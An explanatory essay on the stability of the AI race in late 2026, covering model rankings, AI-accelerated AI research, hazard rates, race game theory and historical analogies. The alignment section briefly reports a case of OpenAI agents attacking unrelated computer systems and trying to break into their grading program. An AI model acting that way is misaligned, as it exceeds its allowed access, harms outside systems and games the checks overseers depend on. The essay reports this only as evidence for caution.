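# Is the Current Path of AI Development Stable, and How Can We Judge Whether It Leads to a Good Future?

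## The AI race at the end of 2026 and the questions it raises

The AI race is the competition among a few companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. In early December 2026, the leaders are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; and Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini. xAI (Grok), Meta (Muse) and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI (Kimi) and DeepSeek, follow. A *frontier developer* is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability so far.

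These companies mostly develop new capabilities about as fast as they can, partly because a rival might otherwise get ahead. Safety research and law lag behind. This combination is the current path of AI development. Whether it can last and whether it leads to a good future are separate questions.

### From computing power to a released model

A modern AI model depends mainly on computing power, or *compute*, which comes from large numbers of specialised chips running in data centres for weeks or months. A developer needs compute to train a new model, to run smaller experiments on how to train a better one, and to answer customers' requests. More compute has traditionally meant a better model, so companies compete for chips and electricity as well as for researchers.

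Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text. Researchers track this stage with the *loss*, a number that falls as the model improves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the loss as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic checker or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan, this is the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

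Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, adds safeguards, and often uses it internally. Some models remain internal. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on a document Anthropic published in August 2026, discusses an unreleased internal model called "Model 2". It scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for the company's Mythos 5. Public rankings therefore lag behind the frontier, and outsiders do not know by how much.

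### How close the leaders are

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, combines the results of nine tests into a single score in the current version of its Intelligence Index. In its ranking of 18 November, Claude Fable 5.2 came first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

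First place has changed hands repeatedly since the summer. When Claude Fable 5 appeared in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. By September that lead was gone: Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Google, which had gone more than seven months without a new large model of its own, then drew level with GPT-6 Astra on 30 September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) placed the new model 23 points above Google's previous one of that class. Its successor stood alone at the top four weeks later with 59 points, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) recorded, while still open only to selected users. Within another three weeks, three newer models had passed it. (Artificial Analysis revised the index several times over these months, so the gaps between models on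 one date mean more than the rise in scores from June to November.)

Companies replace the models customers use just as quickly. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported that Neon replaced Argon in Google's Gemini app about seven weeks after Argon first appeared. Price matters too. On Artificial Analysis's coding tests, Neon scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 but cost $6.86 a task, compared with $15.47 for Fable.

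The top-ranked model overall also does not win every test. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first overall, but on a test of office work in October it finished behind Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Judging by this record, a frontier developer that stopped for a single season should expect a competitor to overtake its best model, perhaps one that had seemed too far behind to do so.

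### AI that helps to build AI

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for the end point, a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and says that nobody has reached it. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), applies the term to the process already under way. This wider sense has the advantage of describing something people can measure. Under it, the end point is called *full* recursive self-improvement.

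Anthropic published such a measurement in September. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. The share was below 1 percent in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Humans still supervised the work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the steep rise deserves more trust than the exact level.

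The work left to humans is mostly judgement about which problems to work on and which results to believe, and the gap between models and humans has narrowed there too. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would do next. Its best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. This shows that the models improved on this test over five months, but not that they have better judgement than researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong.

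AI doing a larger share of the work need not mean faster progress, because the part left to people could hold up the rest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks in the autumn examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year earlier (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration (reported in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

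The doubling is a rough estimate. Lorica notes that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and messier work may have sped up less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Outsiders can see only part of the pattern. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress was steady apart from one jump in the spring, though this argument fails when unreleased models are included.

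If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If each normally supplies half of a year's progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double, from one part plus one to one part plus three. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

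Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, output grows with the square root of each, so a two- to threefold gain without extra compute needs four to nine times the labour. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research moves faster, which raises Cotra's guess for the present to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

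Better AI would then make research faster still. Cotra writes that, extrapolated naively, this leads within a year to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at practically every intellectual task. That forecast depends heavily on the trend continuing. According to Chan and Huamani, METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, but it also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The feedback loop therefore still depends on people, and it can slow down at the steps they carry out.

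### Alignment and the hazard rate

Speed matters for safety because *alignment* is unfinished. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. In a 2026 failure that Amodei recounts, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults. This worry is one of the two reasons the essay gives for developing AI more slowly.

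METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It is hard to judge what a low risk from one generation of models means without knowing how often a new generation arrives and whether the next one is safer.

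The *hazard rate* is a way to keep track of this. It is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Take 1 percent a month, purely as an illustration. The chance of getting through one month is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times:

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886, so the chance of disaster within the year is 1 − 0.886 ≈ 0.114, or about 11 percent.

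If the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe stays at 1 percent, the chance of one within ten years is about 70 percent. If safety work instead halved the monthly risk every year, the ten-year chance would be about 21 percent, and further decades would add almost nothing. Over a long period, then, whether the risk falls matters more than where it starts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The calculation can allow for this, since the monthly risk can rise as models grow more capable and fall as people learn to control them. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and no one has measured the actual monthly risk with that precision.

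### Three questions about the path

*Does competition keep AI development on its present path?* The rankings give some reason to think so. A five-point lead disappeared within about three months, which leaves a leader little room to slow down alone. But competition also keeps changing the conditions the companies face. It speeds up research and brings more dangerous models sooner, and by September it had led the head of one of the three leading companies to call for a slower pace. The pressure to race could therefore be strong today even if the present path cannot continue for long.

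*If the path ends, will it end abruptly, or will people correct it step by step?* Development might continue unchanged until a physical limit or a disaster stops it. Anthropic lists chip production and the electricity grid among the limits that could stall progress, though it considers a stall unlikely. Alternatively, prices, laws, institutions and developers might adjust to each problem as it appears. Such correction takes time, and if development went twice as fast, a legislature would have half as long to react to the same advance.

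*By what standard and method can anyone judge whether a path is good?* A low hazard rate is not a sufficient standard, because people could avoid every disaster and still end up with little say over their own society, or with prosperity that only a few of them share. Even someone who knew exactly what a good future looked like would need a way to judge, decades ahead and from poor evidence, whether the present course led towards it.

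Whether a path is stable is a separate question from whether it is good. Take two towns on a lake that both dump untreated sewage, because treatment costs each town more than its own share of the benefit. A wet spring flushes the lake clean, but by autumn it is as foul as before, so the polluted state is stable but bad. If the towns agree to build treatment works, the water stays clear for years. Then one council runs short of money and switches its plant off, the other sees no reason to keep paying alone, and the dumping resumes permanently, so the clean state was good but fragile. AI development could follow the first pattern if companies resume racing after every accident until one is irrecoverable, or the second if a careful slowdown works well until the first company abandons it.

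## What it means for a moving path to be a stable equilibrium

People who call the AI race a stable equilibrium may have any of four ideas in mind.

- A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If neither lake town would benefit from building a treatment works by itself, dumping by both is a Nash equilibrium.
- A *steady state* is a condition in which nothing changes, like the water level in a bath that drains as fast as it fills.
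- *Dynamic stability* means that a system goes back to its earlier course after a disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl does this. A marble balanced on an upturned bowl is equally still, but a nudge sends it off for good.
- An *absorbing state* is a condition with no way out, such as extinction.

A race can be a Nash equilibrium without being a steady state. Suppose two developers choose every month for five years to go as fast as they can. Their choice stays the same, but their models become far more capable and a possible accident becomes far worse. The equilibrium only means that racing is each developer's best choice in the current situation. Racing changes that situation, so a proof that it was the best choice one year does not show that it will be the best choice the next.

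A Nash equilibrium also does not guarantee dynamic stability. Its definition covers only one party changing course while the others carry on, but an accident or a new law can change everyone's course at once.

### Two games and a rising cost of disaster

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two equally strong developers, A and B, each choose to race or to pace (to develop more slowly than they could, so that safety work keeps up). If both pace, each earns 6. If one races alone, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. If both race, each earns 5. Each developer that races also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which each would lose C.

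Take C = 10 to begin with. Every racing developer then lowers both payoffs by 1 on average. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| C = 10 | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| A races | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A does better by racing whether B paces (7 against 6) or races (3 against 0). The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, although each would get 6 instead of 3 if both paced.

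Now let the models become more dangerous, until C = 30:

| C = 30 | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | −2, 5 |
| A races | 5, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, but pacing is now the best response to a rival that paces. Mutual racing and mutual pacing are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pace with probability q, A earns 8q − 2 on average by pacing and 6q − 1 by racing, so A does better by pacing if q is above one half.

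The switch from one game to the other comes at C = 20, where racing is no longer the better choice against a rival that paces. As C rises further, pacing requires less trust. At C = 22 each developer must be 90 percent sure that the other will pace, and at C = 38 only 10 percent. Above C = 40, pacing is best whatever the rival does.

The two kinds of stability differ in what happens after an accident makes both developers stop for a month. At C = 10, both go back to racing as soon as they can, but at C = 30 they may never go back if each has come to expect the other to hold back. Racing is still a Nash equilibrium at C = 30, but a large enough shock can end it permanently.

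The good outcome when C is above 40 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the second racer adds to the danger, as the first does. If the chance of disaster is instead 20 percent as soon as anyone races, a developer facing a racer gains 4 by joining in, however large C becomes, so each developer will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. The second assumption is that the prize for racing alone grows more slowly than the danger. If the prize rises by one point for every ten points of C, a lone racer always ends up with 7, and pacing by both never becomes an equilibrium.

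Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states considering a race to superintelligence are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their reasoning starts from the case for racing. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, then rivals have reason to attack the project before it finishes, a loss of control would threaten the owner too, and the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own democracy. Each state would therefore rather see nobody build it. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other state 0. With these payoffs a state should hold back if it is more than one-ninth sure that its rival will. (Their table appears to list the column player's payoff first. Read the usual way round, it would make restraint best in every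 case.)

The threshold is low because of the numbers chosen, and another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Suppose it also considers the two outcomes equally bad. If it cares only about its own survival, it will build. Even an enormous danger will stop a state from building only if holding back removes much of that danger.

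### Patterns that strengthen or weaken themselves

In the worked example, C rises because developers race, but no developer sets it. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, call such a quantity a *quasi-parameter*. We can treat it as fixed when we ask whether a pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium today, but the pattern changes it over the years. A pattern is self-reinforcing if these slow changes widen the range of situations in which people would keep to it, and self-undermining if they narrow that range.

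Greif and Laitin's main example is medieval Genoa. From 1096 the city's leading clans governed it together, and each refrained from seizing power because the others were armed. Cooperation made Genoa rich, which gave each clan more to gain by seizing power. The clans entered what Greif and Laitin call an arms race, fortifying their quarters, building networks of clients and teaching their members to avenge the clan's honour. After 1154 a threat from the emperor Frederick Barbarossa kept them together. When civil wars in Germany drew him away in 1164, Genoa fell into a long civil war. The clans had kept the peace without an outside enemy before 1154, but by 1164 their wealth and arms had narrowed the range of conditions under which it could hold.

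From 1194 Genoa hired an outsider each year as its chief magistrate, with soldiers to keep the clans in balance. This worked for a time, but every clan still had reason to arm, and the system collapsed. Venice shared the gains of office among its main clans and chose its ruler partly by repeatedly drawing lots. Its clans had little to gain from private armies and slowly lost importance, so the system became more stable over time.

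Slow undermining is hard to see from outside. People follow established rules because they do not know all the relevant facts, have limited attention and expect others to carry on as before. Greif and Laitin conclude that this kind of change is gradual but looks abrupt, because a crisis reveals to people that the old behaviour no longer benefits them. In the worked example, nothing visible happens as C rises from 10 to 19. Even when C reaches 30, two developers that distrust each other will go on racing out of habit.

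A pattern can also become more entrenched while it becomes less rewarding. Greif and Laitin point to public pensions, which help people live longer and give them less reason to have children. Each pensioner can then expect less, but a growing share of voters depends on the system. The AI race could likewise both undermine and entrench itself. More capable models would make a disaster more harmful, which weakens the case for racing, but they also make a lead more valuable, and investors in data centres need the growth to continue. We need evidence to determine which effect is stronger, because the theory alone doesn't settle it.

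### Path dependence

*Path dependence* means that early and perhaps accidental events have a lasting influence on where a process ends up. The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed it in a 1989 article on competing technologies. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A by ten points, half prefer B by ten points, and they arrive in random order. Each purchase makes that technology one point more attractive to later buyers. At first all buyers follow their own taste. But once A happens to be more than ten buyers ahead, even those whose own taste favours B choose A, and nobody buys B again. If a few of the early buyers had been different, B could have taken the whole market instead.

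Paul David's standard example of path dependence, from 1985, is the QWERTY keyboard. It outlived the typewriters it was designed for because typists had learned it and employers bought machines to suit the typists. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that a rival layout was much better. Their objection matters for any claim that history has trapped people in a bad outcome, but path dependence does not require the surviving option to be worse than its rivals.

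In a stag hunt, early events determine which equilibrium the players settle into, just as the first few buyers determine the outcome in Arthur's market. Two industries with identical payoffs could end up in opposite patterns, one cooperating because its members handled an early accident together and the other racing because someone broke an early promise. So if AI developers are in a stag hunt, their racing today is poor evidence that they had to race.

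### The naval race before 1914

The battleship race between Britain and Germany lasted long enough to test these ideas. Germany's navy bills of 1898 and 1900 planned a fleet aimed at Britain, with two large warships for every three British ones. Dirk Bönker's article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), says that the fleet's architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, expected it to deter Britain and push it into accepting Germany as an equal world power. His plan depended on a guess about Britain's best response. *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (Seligmann, 2016) explains that Britain would have needed at least 90 battleships to be certain of beating 60 German ones, and Tirpitz thought it could neither pay for nor crew that many.

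Tirpitz guessed wrong. Britain built more ships than Germany and kept making them larger and better armed. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, against Germany's 26.

From about 1908, when Germany increased its building to four large ships a year and Britain responded with a huge programme of its own, each side had strong reason to keep building as long as the other did. The race was never a steady state, since HMS *Dreadnought* alone made every earlier battleship out of date in 1906. Yet it survived several attempts to stop it. Winston Churchill, then head of the Admiralty, publicly proposed a pause in battleship building three times. International Churchill Society (2015) presents this as an earnest effort, while Bönker regards the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda.

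Neither game fits these negotiations well. Britain wanted to keep a clear lead at lower cost, and Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, which Britain refused to give. There was no form of mutual restraint that both governments preferred to building, so better inspection or more trust would probably not have been enough.

Germany's effort weakened anyway. 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* reports that German shipbuilding budgets fell 15 percent after 1911 because army spending was rising so fast. The central government could tax only consumption until 1913 and borrowed the money for half of its new battleships. The race had partly undermined itself, since fear of the German fleet helped to bring Britain closer to France and Russia, the two powers against which Germany needed its army. (Britain's agreements with both also protected its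 empire, and the Balkan wars gave every army reasons to grow, so the fleet was only one cause.)

Europe did not become safer as the naval race lost momentum. By October 1913 Tirpitz feared that the whole fleet policy had been in vain, and reflected that Germany might have to gamble on a war. Bönker finds that the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, though it had poisoned relations. The encyclopedia's article on armaments goes further and argues that the race helped draw Britain in, which turned a European war into a world war. A race can therefore be ending and still leave the losing side more willing to take a desperate risk.

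### Is "race" the right word?

Historians disagree about whether even the naval race was real. Revisionists hold that the German fleet did not much worry Britain's naval leaders and that the Admiralty used public alarm to get money from the Treasury. Seligmann rejects this because Britain had ordered 32 of the latest battleships by August 1914 and stationed them facing Germany. Bönker's account partly supports both sides. Germany became a primary concern for British planners only well after 1906, and other threats shaped their plans until then.

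AI has a similar dispute. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separate the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. They argue that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they look for descriptions that would encourage cooperation instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh took the argument further in a 2025 paper on race rhetoric. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on joint research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, includes a quote that calls it a "dangerous fiction" that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage.

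The evidence is mostly about China. Transformer notes that the country's main AI strategy does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan refers to general AI only cautiously, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project. American companies have used the threat of China to argue for contracts and against regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a huge project to build general AI, and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

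Such talk can be self-fulfilling if the countries are in a stag hunt. With C = 30 in the example above, a government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back should hold back too. If speeches and newspaper advertisements lower that estimate to 40 percent, the government should race, and its rival will then have good reason to race too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the talk would make no difference, because racing is best whatever either side believes.

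Advocates of racing usually reply that China would race anyway. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz observes that they make this claim more often than they argue that a race would be worth starting. If China would race anyway, American restraint would only give China the lead. China's published plans do not disprove the claim, because a government can change its plans or keep some of them secret, though it could not easily hide a national concentration of computing power. But the claim still needs evidence. The strength of Chinese companies' models is not enough, because a company can compete hard for customers even if its government has no plan for world domination.

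The companies themselves keep overtaking one another, so it is fair to say they are racing, but that does not mean there is a finish line or that the first to cross it wins everything.

### Signs of a stable or a fragile path

Steady behaviour reveals little about stability, because a self-undermining pattern looks steady until it breaks. Observers can learn more by measuring how long releases and spending take to return to their earlier rate after an accident, a pause or a fall in investment. A quick return each time suggests a stable path. If recovery takes longer after each shock, or stops at a lower rate, the path is becoming fragile. The size of the shock matters too. Genoa's peace held without an outside enemy before 1154 but failed under the same condition ten years later. Similarly, a scare that changes a company's plans today but would have passed unnoticed two years earlier is a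 warning that the path can withstand a narrower range of shocks than before.

What happens to a developer that slows down alone is a direct test of whether racing is a Nash equilibrium. Racing is still the best choice if the developer's customers, researchers and investors leave for faster rivals. But if they stay, perhaps because they value safety or fear liability, one of the main reasons to race is gone.

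Offers to slow down if others do are harder to interpret, because a developer could make the same offer in a stag hunt, where it may want to keep its word, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would gain by breaking it. A developer gives better evidence of which game it is in by letting inspectors in or signing contracts that would make a later sprint expensive, because these steps reduce what it could gain by cheating.

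Budgets can also change before public positions do. Germany's shipbuilding budget began to shrink after 1911, but its naval leaders were still struggling to admit defeat in 1914. The AI race could similarly weaken while company leaders still promise to win it. Possible signs include cancelled chip orders, growing dependence on borrowed money, or a lasting shift of computing power from new capabilities to safety work.

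## When racing is each developer's best choice

The payoffs in the example with developers A and B were invented. Game theorists have also built models that derive the payoffs from more basic quantities, such as how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions or how quickly safety research advances. We can use such a model to work out exactly when racing is the best choice and what would have to change to make another choice better.

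### A race with a single choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a contest between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

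A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.) If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

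s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to be harmed by its own lack of caution. If enmity falls to 0.5, five teams run a 60 percent risk, while two teams take full precautions.

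More knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes this race more dangerous. Suppose all capabilities are public and the best team leads the second by Δ. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level Δ lower than the leader's, which stops being worthwhile once Δ equals the leader's safety level times the enmity e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

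With two teams, μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk if no team knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if every team knows every team's. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, gives a team a reason to gamble that it wouldn't otherwise have. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, but it is still safest for them to know neither.

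Each team in this model chooses only once, so no team can slow down, see whether its rivals do the same, and speed up again if they do not. Waiting has no value either, because teams can only trade safety for speed and do not learn more about safety while they hold back. Armstrong and colleagues noted that one could add a dynamic process. Without one, the model can explain why teams cut corners, but not whether they could stop together or how long a slowdown would last.

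### Two developers that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) provides such a process. In its model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between zero and one. Development below the threshold is safe. When the more capable firm is above it, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow with how far that firm is above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

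Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. A discount rate r measures how much less a firm values a dollar next year than a dollar today.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour:

- In the *racing profile*, both firms go at full speed in every situation.
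- In the *pacing profile*, firms that are level race while they are below the threshold, move along it at speed g once they reach it, and pause if they are somewhat above it. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. The leader does whatever pays best given that the follower is racing, which can mean waiting for it at once or racing on for a while first.

They then ask when each profile is a *Markov perfect equilibrium*. In this kind of equilibrium, which applies to games played over time, each firm's choice depends only on the current situation and is its best choice in every situation, including ones the firms never expect to reach.

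### The three regions in numbers

In the simplest case, the hazard λ is the same at any distance above the threshold. In this example, α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, all per year, and both firms start at the threshold.

If both developers pace forever, there is no hazard, and profits grow at g × (α − β) = 0.05 a year. With a discount rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 dollars for each dollar of current yearly profit. If both race forever, profits grow at 0.10 a year, but the hazard λ in effect adds to the discount rate, because a firm might not survive to collect its profits. Racing is therefore worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ), which is also 10 dollars at a hazard of 0.05 a year but 6.7 dollars at 0.10.

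This calculation compares joint payoffs. If two firms could decide together, they would choose to pace when the hazard is above 0.05. The calculation does not show whether a firm should keep racing when its rival races.

Suppose a firm is ahead of its rival and exactly on the threshold, and the rival will race whatever happens. Compared with pacing, racing adds (1 − g) × α = 0.15 to the yearly growth of the leader's profits but exposes it to the hazard. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally in both cases, so β doesn't affect the leader's choice. The leader should keep racing as long as the hazard is no higher than 0.15. When both firms speed up together, each gains 0.15 from its own progress and loses (1 − g) × β = 0.10 from its rival's, so the net gain is 0.05, which is the first cutoff.

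| Hazard per year | Both pace forever | Both race forever | Which profile is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | racing only |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | both |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | both |
| 0.15 | 10 | 5 | both |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | pacing only |

The middle region is a coordination problem like the stag hunt. Its width is (1 − g) × β, so it grows with the harm that one firm's progress does to the other. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the joint payoffs would be the same as in the table, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.30. Fierce competition for customers can therefore keep firms in a race that both would rather leave, even though it does not change what either would get if they left together. The same three regions also appear in other models. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), only unsafe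 development is an equilibrium at low risk, both safe and unsafe development are equilibria at intermediate risk, and only safe development is an equilibrium at high risk.

The upper cutoff depends on requiring each choice to be best in every situation. If two firms are level and one is certain that the other will race, it never gains by slowing down alone, just as in the earlier example where a single racer created all the danger. Above 0.15, racing fails this requirement because a firm that found itself ahead would want to slow down, so neither firm can believe that the other would race in every situation. This might not reassure a developer that doubts its rival will act sensibly.

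Firms can be indifferent between racing and pacing because they count only their own lost profits, but the choice matters greatly to everyone else. At a hazard of 0.05, racing brings a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years and makes disaster certain eventually, while pacing along the threshold brings no risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about others' losses.

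Some public remarks by the heads of AI companies fit the middle region. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July, read this as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. Such remarks are weak evidence, but they are hard to reconcile with the region where racing is the only equilibrium.

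### How firms could hold each other to a slower pace

Firms can respond to past behavior as well as the current situation. For example, they could pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever once either has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each prefers it to permanent racing. In the middle region, the threat to race is credible because racing is an equilibrium there, so a firm whose rival starts racing does best to race too. That incentive makes a slowdown fragile, but it also helps sustain one by discouraging either firm from speeding up first.

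Moving from racing to pacing is harder because one developer has to slow down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival is still racing. The firm ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. They chose these numbers for illustration, so we can't infer much about real companies from the size of the loss. But the example shows that racing can be an equilibrium even when a firm would lose very little by trying to leave it.

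Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because racing then gets a firm only slightly further than pacing would. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked case, the two cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. A hazard of 0.10, which was between the cutoffs, is now above both, so only pacing remains an equilibrium.

Faster safety progress does less to discourage racing if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. It keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, where the danger is small, so it reduces the risk of racing along with the benefit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the cutoffs stay above zero even as g approaches the top speed of development. With the profit and discount rates used above, racing remains an equilibrium for any g if each unit of capability above the threshold adds less than 0.015 to the yearly hazard. Better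 funding for safety research can widen the range in which firms would pace, but it cannot guarantee that they will.

### Why a pause does not end the danger at once

A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it, like the risk of an asteroid strike. A *step risk* comes from moving to a new condition and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. According to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the distinction appears to go back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. AI can plausibly bring both. A model that helps criminals break into computers is dangerous for as long as they can use it, while the risk that a new model escapes its developer's control comes largely from building it.

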